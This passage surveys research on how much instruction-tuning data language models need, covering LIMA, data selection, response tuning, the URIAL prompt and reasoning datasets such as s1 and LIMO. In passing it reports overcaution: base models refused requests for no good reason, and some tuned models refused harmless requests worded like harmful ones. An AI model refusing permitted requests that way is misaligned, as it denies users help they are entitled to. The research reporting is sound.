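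In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two open base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on the LIMA examples or on one of two larger sets. The larger sets had 59,300 examples for the 7B model and 56,200 for the 30B, and leaned towards short answers. The 30B's set included many reading-comprehension and mathematics problems. The team then used both kinds of test, running 34 benchmarks and having GPT-4 choose between pairs of open-ended answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts.

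On the benchmarks, the LIMA examples improved both base models, but the larger sets improved them more. Size didn't explain the larger sets' advantage, since a random 5,000 examples did as well as all 59,300 for the 7B model, and a random 1,000 did as well as all 56,200 for the 30B model. Jha and colleagues concluded that the advantage depended on whether the data contained tasks like those in the tests.

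By contrast, GPT-4 preferred the 30B model tuned on LIMA to the one tuned on the full larger set in 60.7% of comparisons, and to the one tuned on the random 1,000 in 79.5%. The other 55,200 examples made no difference to benchmark scores, but they apparently improved the open-ended answers, since the full-set model lost to the LIMA model less often than the 1,000-example model did. Whether a small set is enough can therefore depend on the test, even for the same model and data.

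Combining the two kinds of data worked well on both tests. The 30B model tuned on 1,000 examples of each kind came very close to the full-set model on the benchmarks and won 46.7% of comparisons with the LIMA-only model. The 7B model tuned on LIMA and 5,000 other examples won 65.1%.

These results are somewhat uncertain because the team trained each model only once and GPT-4 could not declare a tie. Style may also have influenced GPT-4's choices. The LIMA-tuned models tended to write longer answers with bullet points, and Jha and colleagues note that GPT-4 is known to favour long, confident, bulleted answers. They didn't check how far length explained its choices.

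An attractive style can make answers less accurate. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) show that tuned models can begin with a correct answer and then invent further details. They suspect that the models imitate the length and detail of the training responses even when they lack the knowledge to do so accurately. Responses from a model trained on simplified versions of the same data supported this explanation.

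Ghosh and colleagues also found a plateau with LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Increasing the data from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000 did not significantly change GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth or engagement. More data did have an effect under ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights and is what LIMA used, but the effect was partly harmful. This method changed the models' choice of words much more than LoRA did, and models trained with it on the larger sets gave less factual and less useful answers than a LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples.

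### Selected sets against random ones

If a good small set can rival a much larger one, an automatic way of choosing it would be useful. One of the simplest methods is to take the longest responses. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest responses in the Alpaca data. GPT-4 rated the resulting model above one tuned on LIMA's examples in 46.3% of comparisons and below it in 28.3%.

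A judge that favours long answers could produce such a result, so the researchers checked for this. The two models wrote responses of similar length, so GPT-4 can't have been choosing on length alone. In 71% of 425 comparisons, people told to ignore length also preferred the model tuned on the 1,000 longest responses to one tuned on the whole Alpaca set. LIMA's set performed about as well with the 13-billion-weight Llama-2. But choosing the longest responses takes no human judgement, and it came close to careful curation and sometimes beat it. GPT-3.5 had given most of these 1,000 responses only 3.5 out of 5, too low for AlpaGasus, a well-known method that selects examples by such scores.

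When a selected subset matches or beats the full dataset, the selection may not be the reason, because a random subset of the same size might do equally well. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) tested this across more than 60 combinations of dataset, selection method and size. No method consistently beat random selection on every benchmark. On one dataset, the best method for choosing 5,000 examples was the worst for choosing 10,000. Selection could also cost more than it saved. Tuning on all 52,000 Alpaca examples cost about $16 in computing, while choosing a subset with one method cost $111.

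Selection looks more useful for large collections. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose from a pool of 5.8 million examples. Most of the methods they tested did worse than random selection. The best, RDS+, selects training examples that resemble a few samples of the tasks the developer cares about. It compares the model's internal representations of the texts and takes the closest match to each sample in turn. Training on 326,000 examples selected this way, about 6% of the pool, worked nearly as well as training on the whole pool, and training on more than a million worked better. The samples usually came from the tests the team used for scoring, which favours the method, but RDS+ did almost as well with samples from an unrelated set of user questions.

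Although 6% is a small share, 326,000 examples are 326 times as many as LIMA had. The random baselines in the same work also show that quantity can matter. Llama 2 7B averaged 41.1 across seven tests after training on 10,000 examples drawn evenly from the pool's sources, and 47.5 after training on 326,000. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat answers, rose from 29.0 to 43.2. LIMA's flat curve therefore doesn't hold for instruction data in general. The pool is more varied than filtered Stack Exchange answers, so additional examples were more likely to contain something new. But training on the larger set also involved about 33 times as many weight updates, and the comparison can't separate the effect of new content from that of additional training.

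Later work mostly suggests that variety also matters. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) compared sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples and found that larger sets generally did better, though some smaller sets with more varied responses outperformed larger, less varied ones. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) scored examples by their expected benefit. In three of five instruction-tuning setups, a set of half top-scoring and half random examples did better than one with only top-scoring examples.

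Choosing the hardest examples has worked less well. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) measured how much putting an example in the prompt helps a model with related instructions, and found that harder examples tended to help less. They report that selecting by this measure beats existing methods when the budget is small. But *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports that length was a surprisingly strong criterion for choosing 40,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tülu 3, an open instruction dataset.

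In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) suggest that random selection works well because it covers the range of the full data. On three question-answering datasets, random sets often matched or beat sets chosen by five measures of difficulty. The random sets also had better coverage, and across methods, better coverage went with higher accuracy. They acknowledge that this evidence is a correlation. They then designed a method that selects only for coverage, by grouping similar examples into clusters and taking one from each.

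They tried it on a varied sample of 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, with a 7-billion-weight model. Trained on 2,500 examples, the model scored 62.6 on MMLU and 48.8 on a set of reasoning problems. Trained on all 50,000, it scored 62.2 and 48.5. But MMLU scores hardly depended on the data, staying between 59.6 and 62.7 for every method and every size from 500 to 12,500 examples. The superficial alignment hypothesis would predict this for a test of knowledge.

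Coding, by contrast, improved with more data. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 2,500 examples chosen for coverage gave a score of 31.8, 12,500 chosen the same way gave 40.2, and the full 50,000 gave 45.9. A random 2,500 gave 36.5. *DS$^2$-Instruct* (2026) likewise reports that a model tuned on generated examples for specialised subjects was still improving at 6,000 examples, the largest number tested. Skills like these may keep improving well beyond a thousand examples, and later studies of reasoning describe continuing gains with power laws.

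## Instruction following without instruction examples (2023–2024)

If a thousand examples can turn a base model into a usable assistant, removing parts of those examples and training again can help show which parts matter. Each example contains an instruction, a response and a link between the two. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt and colleagues removed first the instructions, then the variety of tasks, and finally the training itself. In each case, the models still followed instructions to some degree.

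### Responses alone

In a method called response tuning, the team replaced every instruction in the LIMA examples (1,030, including the dialogues) with an empty string but kept the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Ordinary instruction tuning lowers −log p(y | x) for a response y to an instruction x, whereas response tuning lowers −log p(y). During training, the model might see a recipe for tiramisu but never the request for one. In use, it receives requests as usual.

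The researchers applied response tuning to Llama-2-7B and to OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers had not intentionally put instruction data into its pretraining. They compared each result with the same base model tuned on the complete examples. A language model judged the responses to AlpacaEval instructions, with a correction for length. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of its comparisons, while the untuned base model won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

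A decent answer can lose to a better one, so this kind of win rate doesn't measure the share of acceptable answers. Hewitt and colleagues found that typical base-model output wins a low single-digit percentage of comparisons, while models that give reasonable responses win more than 10%.

They also ruled out two simple explanations. The first was that the words "user" and "assistant" in the markers suggested a conversation to the model, but the win rate was still 41.8% when the letters A and B replaced them. The second was that some responses gave the instruction away by restating the request at the start. After GPT-4 flagged and rewrote 99 such responses, response-tuned OLMo-7B had a win rate of 43.3%, almost the same as before.

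A third test looked for the missing link in the base model. Take an instruction x with its own response y, and a response y′ to some other instruction. The researchers counted how often

p(y | x) > p(y′ | x).

A model that ignored the instruction would pass about half the time. Base Llama-2-7B passed in 80.4% of cases and its instruction-tuned version in 77.4%. For OLMo-7B, the rates were 74.5% and 74.3%. The base models therefore matched responses to instructions about as well as the tuned ones, although they hardly ever produced a response.

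Hypothetical numbers show how both can be true. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives 1% probability to a recipe, 0.01% to directions for changing a tyre, and 98.99% to text that isn't an answer, such as further requests. If response tuning makes every answer-like text 1,000 times as likely relative to the rest, the weights become 1,000, 10 and 98.99, and the recipe's share rises to about 90%. The training never connected the recipe with the request. It raised both answers by the same factor, so the recipe is still 100 times as likely as the tyre directions, as it was in the base model.

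An independent team obtained similar results with newer models and human raters. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained four base models on the responses from LIMA and two larger datasets. Three students rated the answers to 805 instructions and judged 94% to 99% of the untuned models' answers unacceptable. For Llama-3.1-8B with the LIMA data, the unacceptable share fell to 13% after training on responses alone and to 7% after training on full examples. Across all four models and three datasets, 2% to 18% of answers were unacceptable after training on responses alone.

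The responses do not even need to be written as answers. In another trial, the team had GPT-4o rewrite 1,000 news passages in a friendly assistant's tone, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result. The model replied appropriately to diverse instructions, in the concise style of the passages. The rewriting matters, however, because it gave the passages much of an assistant's manner.

### Refusals without the requests

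Refusing is harder because the model has to recognise which requests to refuse. An and colleagues mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary responses, again without instructions. They then gave the models harmful requests from four test sets.

In response tuning, which trains a model on responses without the requests, adding 500 refusals to the LIMA responses raised Gemma-2-9B's average refusal rate from 24% to 72%. Training on the same refusals paired with their requests gave 80%. The smaller Gemma-2-2B went only from 24% to 25% with response tuning, but reached 69% with paired training. Across all combinations of model and dataset, refusal rates with 500 examples ranged from 25% to 88% for response tuning and from 69% to 93% for paired training. The team describes response tuning as approaching paired training, but this holds only for some models.

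In one combination, Llama-3.1-8B with LIMA, the response-tuned model refused more harmful requests than the model tuned on paired data, 85% against 77%. But it also refused more harmless requests worded like harmful ones, 29% against 13%, so some of the extra refusals look indiscriminate.

Including the requests also reduced the number of examples needed. Gemma-2-9B needed 500 refusals without requests to reach the rate it achieved with 100 paired refusals. The refusals alone still contained some of the missing information, because they often stated what was being declined and why. One was a refusal to help with violence towards animals. A base model that can tell which requests involve animal cruelty needs little more than that sentence to apply the policy, but the weaker results suggest that not every model makes the connection reliably.

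### One narrow task

Response tuning still shows a model the right kind of output, since LIMA's responses are varied and helpful. Hewitt and colleagues also removed that variety by limiting each dataset of instructions and responses to a single task, such as writing a poem with a given title or a recipe for a named dish. If a model simply copied the distribution of its training responses, one trained on poems would answer a request for travel advice with a poem.

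The table gives win rates against the same base model tuned on LIMA.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |

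Every task except chess produced a model that answered general requests. A model trained only on poems, for example, would write a biography when asked for one. The chess-tuned models answered almost everything with a chess game. The researchers suggest this may be because games begin with one of very few moves, so the training makes the first tokens nearly certain.

The narrow training did leave traces. The mathematics dataset ends every solution with four hash signs and a number, and the model tuned on it ended most of its answers that way, whatever the subject. Only when a request closely resembled a school mathematics problem did the whole answer follow the style of the dataset. The effect of the data thus depended on how similar the new request was to the old ones. (Some narrow datasets do change a model's character well outside their subject, which is a different effect from learning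 to answer.)

These win rates are all well below those of response tuning, so good and varied responses do help. Still, a few hundred poems contain no information about how to write a biography. The researchers therefore warn that a developer who tunes a model for one task should test it as if it were a general chatbot, because it may well behave like one.

### Three rules in place of training

Why would such different datasets all have this effect? Hewitt and colleagues guessed that the change from base model to instruction follower is simple, so that many kinds of training make it by accident. To test the guess, they wrote the change by hand. At each step they multiplied the base model's probability for every possible next token by a probability from a set of rules:

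p(token) ∝ p_base(token) × p_rules(token).

The sign ∝ means the products must still be divided by their total so that they add up to 1. Each rule gives a token a score, and p_rules is proportional to e raised to the sum of the token's scores. Each extra point therefore multiplies the token's weight by about 2.7.

The first rule ends the answer sooner by giving the end-of-text token a score that grows steadily with the answer's length, reaching 15t/250 after t tokens. The second changes the scores of fifteen words and symbols by fixed amounts. "I" loses 5 points and "should" loses 6, because the base model tended to use such words to refuse requests for no good reason. The rule also penalises pieces of the chat markers, and adds a point to exclamation marks, line breaks and the symbols for lists and headings. The third discourages repetition by subtracting 1.5 points from any token already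 in the answer.

Suppose a user asks what tiramisu is, and the base model has only four candidates for the first token of its reply. The base probabilities are invented, but the scores are real.

| Token | Base probability | Score | Multiplier | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.60 | −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0040 | 1.3% |
| We | 0.20 | −3 | 0.0498 | 0.0100 | 3.3% |
| Tiramisu | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.1500 | 50.0% |
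| # (a heading) | 0.05 | +1 | 2.718 | 0.1359 | 45.3% |

The products add up to 0.2999, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The base model would have begun with "I", perhaps on the way to "I don't know". The combined model begins with "Tiramisu", which the rules don't mention, because they removed the competing words. The other two rules have no effect on the first word. After 100 tokens, one gives the end-of-text token a score of 6, which multiplies its weight by about 400, and the other reduces the weight of every word already used to less than a quarter of what it was.

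Llama-2-7B combined with all three rules won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned model, about as many as the best model trained on a single task. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate, to 10.4% without the ending rule, 14.3% without the penalty for repetition and 16.3% without the fixed shifts.

The intervention uses 17 numbers (15 fixed scores, one rate and one penalty), which are the same for every request. Its training volume is zero by any measure, since the model was not trained on any examples and its weights did not change. However, the researchers adjusted the numbers by hand, testing them on a separate set of 56 instructions.

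The answers are also poorer than the win rate might suggest. The team published three without selecting them for quality, and judged only one really good, an explanation of kickball. When asked how US states got their names, the model described the country's size and its first European settlers, and the published part of the answer did not explain the names.

### Which tokens change

A year earlier, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had compared base and tuned models token by token to see where tuning makes a difference. They had a tuned model answer a request, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer up to that point, and recorded how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

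Across 1,000 requests, the token Llama-2-7B-chat produced was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The team called the remaining positions "shifted". They found similar results with two models that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, and put the shifted share at 5% to 8% overall.

Many of the shifted tokens were greetings, connectives and openings of lists, such as "Hello", "However" and "Here". Others belonged to warnings and refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Tokens that stated facts mostly did not shift. For example, in an answer about a dog breed, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" and the words for the animal's weight first. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

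Lin and colleagues take this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the percentages somewhat understate the change. At every position, the base model was continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun. On its own, it might have asked another question at the first token, and everything after that would have been different. Some shifted tokens also change the model's conduct, not just its style. "Sorry" in place of "Sure" can be the difference between refusing to help with a crime and helping with it. Hewitt and colleagues compare the situation to chess, where a weak program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, yet finding the other 5% could be very complicated. Their own three rules are better evidence of simplicity, because they show that a crude correction is enough to get answers.

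### A prompt instead of tuning

If a base model can complete an answer well once given a good opening, a suitable prompt might replace tuning altogether. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL, which goes before every request to the base model. It contains a general description of a helpful and harmless assistant, followed by three example exchanges. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long, or about one token for every 740 in the LIMA set. Two of the examples give friendly answers with numbered lists. In the third, the assistant declines to help someone torture a friend and suggests other ways of dealing with a theft.

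GPT-4 graded answers to 800 requests on a scale of 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded answers to another 200 for safety. The average scores are below.

| Base model | Minimal template | URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

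On Llama-2-7B, the prompt thus closed about 90% of the gap between the minimal template and the tuned model, and on the two stronger base models it scored higher than tuning. More examples didn't reliably help. Going from three to eight raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 but lowered its other grades. Retrieving the most relevant examples for each request from a collection of 800,000 did worse than using the three fixed ones, averaging 3.72. More than half of that difference comes from the safety score, which the refusal example and the description of the assistant directly addressed.

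The grading favours this kind of prompt because engagement is one of the six grades, and the examples have an engaging tone, with a greeting at the start and an offer of further help at the end. People who compared pairs of answers agreed with the automatic judgements 87.8% of the time, but people can like a warm tone too. The team doesn't recommend the prompt as a general replacement for tuning, and says that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need it.

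Deleting the instructions also works with examples in the prompt. When An and colleagues removed the users' requests from the URIAL prompt but kept the answers, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B got similar scores.

### Was the mapping already there?

The natural inference is that a base model has already learned to connect instructions with suitable responses, and that tuning makes it act on the connection. An and colleagues' benchmark results are consistent with this. On six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, each of their four untuned models averaged higher than any of its tuned versions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 59.9 untuned, 56.2 after tuning on the full Alpaca examples and 54.1 after tuning on the responses alone. New ability of the kind these tests measure therefore doesn't explain why raters found the tuned model's answers acceptable.

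Training on instructions paired with responses still works better than training on responses alone. On a test that breaks each request into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 36% of them untuned, 69% after response tuning and 77% after tuning on full examples. Results were similar for the other three models, with response tuning achieving 80% to 90% of the gain from full examples. Response-tuned models tended to fail on details. For example, when asked to put two keywords, separated by a semicolon, in brackets after each of five exam questions, the response-tuned model put them before the questions and used commas. A model can apparently learn from pretraining that a request calls for an answer, but still benefit from examples in which the answer does exactly what the request specified.

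Larger models had less need for training examples that pair instructions with responses. Raters accepted 84% of the answers from response-tuned Gemma-2-2B and 90% from Gemma-2-9B, and the larger model also came closer to its instruction-tuned counterpart. The larger model was also pretrained on four times as many tokens, so size may not be the only reason.

None of the headline results measures correctness well. The judges compared the overall quality of answers with those from a lightly tuned model of 7 to 9 billion parameters, rather than a leading chatbot. One of the single-task models gave a fluent, on-topic answer to the question about the states' names, but it wrongly listed Georgia among the states named after Native American tribes and traced Kentucky's name to a Colonel James Kent. A win rate of 20% or 30% shows that a model responds to requests, but not how often its answers are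 correct.

A more serious objection is that the base models may have seen instruction data during pretraining. Public web text contains chatbot transcripts, and some developers now add instruction data to pretraining on purpose. If Llama-2 was trained on many such transcripts, the connection would still predate the tuning, but it would have come from instruction examples, and the effect attributed to the small tuning set would be due to a much larger one. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rely on OLMo-7B, where the results were much the same. An and colleagues also repeated their main test on OLMo-7B. They also argue that their other base models can't have seen much text in the chat format they used, since these models answered so badly before tuning. This argument is weaker, because transcripts in other formats could have taught the connection without making a model respond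 to this one.

Evidence from OLMo-7B makes deliberate instruction data an unlikely explanation, but doesn't rule out stray transcripts. Even a perfectly clean dataset would contain questions and answers. LLaMA's pretraining text, for example, included Stack Exchange, and An and colleagues suggest that models may learn from its threads how responses relate to requests. If so, the thousand examples seem powerful partly because the model had already trained on billions of tokens of similar material.

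Evidence from newer models is suggestive but less direct. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, Thomas (2025) had Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small base model, continue a conversation written as a transcript. The model sensibly explained the difference between reality and fiction. Its documentation mentions no instruction training, but that is only weak evidence that its pretraining contained no instruction data. Thomas recalls first getting the idea from an OpenAI model that he thought was a base model, and later learning that it had been instruction-tuned.

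Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base models with their fine-tuned versions, including four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They measured how similar the two versions' internal representations were at each of the layers through which a model processes text. In the largest model, similarity stayed above 0.98 (where 1 means identical structure) through most of the layers and fell to about 0.94 at the last one. This fits the idea that tuning mostly changes how a model turns what it has computed into words. But when the team trained only the middle layers, accuracy on school mathematics problems reached 37.5%, compared with 28% for standard LoRA on all layers. The layers that ordinary tuning changes most are therefore not necessarily the ones where training improves a skill most.

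## How mathematics and reasoning improve with more examples (2024–2026)

Preference ratings measure skill poorly, but mathematics problems have a single correct answer, so researchers can count how many a model solves after training on 100, 1,000 or more examples. These counts are the strongest evidence that volume matters in instruction tuning.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that LIMA and its successors had mainly tested chat, where most of the improvement is cosmetic. They chose four skills with objective tests: school mathematics, programming, following explicit constraints, and "multihop" questions, which need one fact to find another. For example, a model must work out that Shirley Temple starred in the film *Kiss and Tell* before it can say what government position the film's star held. They fine-tuned base models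 of 7 or 8 billion weights from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or until a dataset ran out. They also trained Llama models of 13 and 70 billion weights. Every run adjusted all the weights for three epochs.

### Accuracy as a power law

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. The team found that accuracy P depends on the number of examples D roughly as

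P = a · D^(1/b).

For Llama-3 8B in mathematics, a is 19.47% and b is 7.66, so the exponent is about 0.13. The formula gives an accuracy of 35.5% with 100 examples (19.47 × 100^0.13), 48.0% with 1,000 and 62.4% with all 7,500. The model trained on 1,000 examples actually scored 46.5%. Under the formula, every tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by 1.35. Each additional hundred examples adds about 1.4 percentage points on average between 100 and 1,000 and only 0.2 between 1,000 and 7,500, and the gains keep shrinking without reaching zero.

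The fitted curves for Llama-3 8B give these figures for the other skills.

| Skill | Largest training set | Accuracy with 100 examples | Accuracy with the largest set | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7,500 | 35.5% | 62.4% | × 1.35 |
| Multihop questions | 2,700 | 20.9% | 31.9% | × 1.34 |
| Programming | 10,000 | 33.0% | 40.2% | × 1.10 |
| Constraints (Conifer data) | 5,000 | 45.7% | 63.5% | × 1.21 |
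| Constraints (Dolly data) | 15,000 | 38.5% | 48.8% | × 1.12 |

Programming improved much more slowly than mathematics. Constraint-following improved more with 5,000 examples from Conifer than with 15,000 from Dolly, a general collection. Conifer's prompts contain many explicit requirements, like those in the test.

The formula can only describe the range the team tested. For mathematics, it reaches 100% at about 280,000 examples and keeps rising, although accuracy can't exceed 100%. A power law for errors would avoid this because errors would never fall below zero. If errors fell as D^−0.1, where D is the number of examples, going from 100 to 10,000 examples would leave 63% of them. Some of the fits are also imprecise. The multihop curve predicts 28% at 1,000 examples, but the team reports 36% for a model trained on that many, on a test of only 100 questions.

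Models trained on more examples also received more weight updates. In mathematics, the number of updates rose from 150 with 100 examples to about 1,400 with 7,500, even though the team used larger batches for larger datasets. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the extra updates rather than the new content. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation, because the trend was similar on GSM1k, a private set of comparable problems.

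### Format errors and reasoning errors

To see what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues examined wrong answers from the base model and from versions trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. The training responses for mathematics and multihop questions follow a fixed format, posing and answering smaller questions before giving a final answer. GPT-4o checked each wrong answer for errors in format, reasoning and, in mathematics, arithmetic. One answer could have several errors.

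Format errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as more examples were added, up to the full set. For Llama-3 8B, the total number of mistakes closely tracked the number of reasoning errors, with an r² of 0.98 in mathematics and 0.99 on multihop questions, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The r² for format errors was lower, at 0.93 in mathematics and 0.83 on multihop questions.

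These correlations are less informative than they look, because they compare only four versions of a model and because the mathematics prompt stated that the answer GPT-4o was checking was incorrect. A wrong answer in the right format must contain an error of reasoning or arithmetic, so the two counts would have risen and fallen together anyway. The difference in timing is better evidence, since after 100 examples the format was mostly right but the model still got nearly two thirds of the problems wrong.

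The team also compared 1,000 LIMA examples with 1,000 from the mathematics set, again on Llama-3 8B. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics-tuned model 46.5%. But GPT-4o, given the LIMA team's judging prompt, judged the LIMA-tuned model's response better in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics-tuned model's better in 0.24%. On multihop questions, GPT-4o's judgements did agree with accuracy. A judge can therefore rank models in the opposite order to a test of skill, which adds to the doubts about LIMA's plateau.

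Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. Their results support it for format but count against the idea that a small set of examples is enough for skill. The results don't show where the skill comes from, because more examples could make a model more reliable at a method it had already learned in pretraining. Some researchers also reply that whether performance levels off as examples are added is the wrong test of the hypothesis.

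### Learning and using new facts

The hypothesis also holds that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining. To test this, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ends. They wrote a direct question about each event, such as which artist had the most-streamed song on Spotify in 2023, and a multihop question, such as who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version already tuned on older multihop questions.

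| How the model received the events | Base model, multihop accuracy | Multihop-tuned model, multihop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the events | 37% | 55% |
| The relevant event in the prompt | 34% | 71% |

Fine-tuning on the events clearly added usable information to both models. The team says that earlier reasoning training also made the model better at absorbing new facts, but the table supports this less clearly. This fine-tuning raised the base model's accuracy by 25 points and the tuned model's by 28, which is hardly a difference on 100 questions. Earlier training helped far more when the event was in the prompt, with a gain of 44 points against 22. It seems to have improved the model's ability to use a fact more than its ability to store one. Both models still invented details about the events, though the tuned model did so less often.

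### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025, two teams reported large gains in much harder mathematics from about a thousand examples. Each example contained a long reasoning trace, which is a written record of the steps leading to an answer, including checks of intermediate results and sometimes backtracking.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. They removed questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve, then sampled 1,000 examples from 50 subject areas, favouring longer traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems for strong high-school students; MATH500, which has 500 competition problems; and GPQA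 Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level.

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Random selection | 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| The team's selection | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| The whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek's R1 traces | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

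Training on the whole pool took 394 processor-hours instead of 7 and solved one more AIME problem. With 30 problems, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so a real benefit could easily go undetected. DeepSeek's model did considerably better with 800 times as many examples, but its traces came from a different model, R1. The source of the traces may matter a good deal, because another model in the comparison reached 63.3% on AIME with only 17,000 examples from R1. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could match DeepSeek's result.

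They also raised their model's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7% without further training. When the model was about to end its reasoning, they suppressed the end marker and added the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. The score therefore depends partly on how long the model reasons, and a thousand long traces could plausibly teach it to reason longer.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting model on only 817 examples. They filtered tens of millions of problems down to those that even strong reasoning models often failed, then chose solutions with clear steps and frequent checks. The model's AIME score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% and its MATH500 score from 79.4% to 94.8%. The two teams reported different scores for the starting model, probably because they tested it differently. Training on 500 past AIME problems gave an AIME score 16 points higher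 than training on 500 easy ones. With another set of 500 problems, training on the best-organised solutions gave a score about 15 points higher than training on the most cursory ones.

Both teams explain their results by what the model had learned before fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already exposed the model to large amounts of reasoning, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues propose that the number of examples needed depends on how complete the model's knowledge is and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, rather than on how hard the task is.

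The count of a thousand examples also excludes earlier instruction data, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through its developer's post-training, unlike the base models that Raghavendra and colleagues used. Training on the thousand traces turned an existing assistant into one that reasons at length.

### Larger reasoning sets

The OpenThoughts project builds open datasets of reasoning traces, and its models kept improving as the training data grew well beyond a thousand examples. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, report results for four generations of models with 7 billion weights.

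| Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% | 27.4% |
| 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% | 38.8% |
| 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% | 64.5% |

Volume can't account for all of this improvement. Between the last two generations, the number of examples grew by only a fifth, but the AIME 2025 score rose by almost 15 points. The team also ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build the data between those generations, and changed the model that writes the traces from R1 to QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B was the better teacher, even though it scores lower than R1 on the target tests.

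Guha and colleagues still found large benefits from scale. One effective method was to sample up to 16 answers to each question, which adds examples without adding questions. Drawing questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing eight or sixteen, so variety didn't help here as it had in general instruction data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on their dataset also outperformed the same model trained on LIMO or on a revised version of the s1 data.

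Ye and colleagues found that training on larger sets could produce worse results than training on their small one. Their starting model averaged 49.9% over ten tests. It scored 72.8% after training on their set, 58.3% after training on OpenThoughts' 114,000 examples, and 32.3% after training on 100,000 from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. The NuminaMath examples therefore made the model much worse, which Ye and colleagues blame on uncurated solutions.

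### How much depended on the base model

Ye and colleagues also trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and size as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but was pretrained on poorer mathematical and programming data. After training on the examples, it scored 10.0% on AIME, against 57.1% for the newer model, and about 60% on MATH500, against 94.8%. The 817 examples were far from enough to make up for weaker pretraining. The comparison doesn't show how much they improved the older model, because Ye and colleagues don't give its scores before this training.

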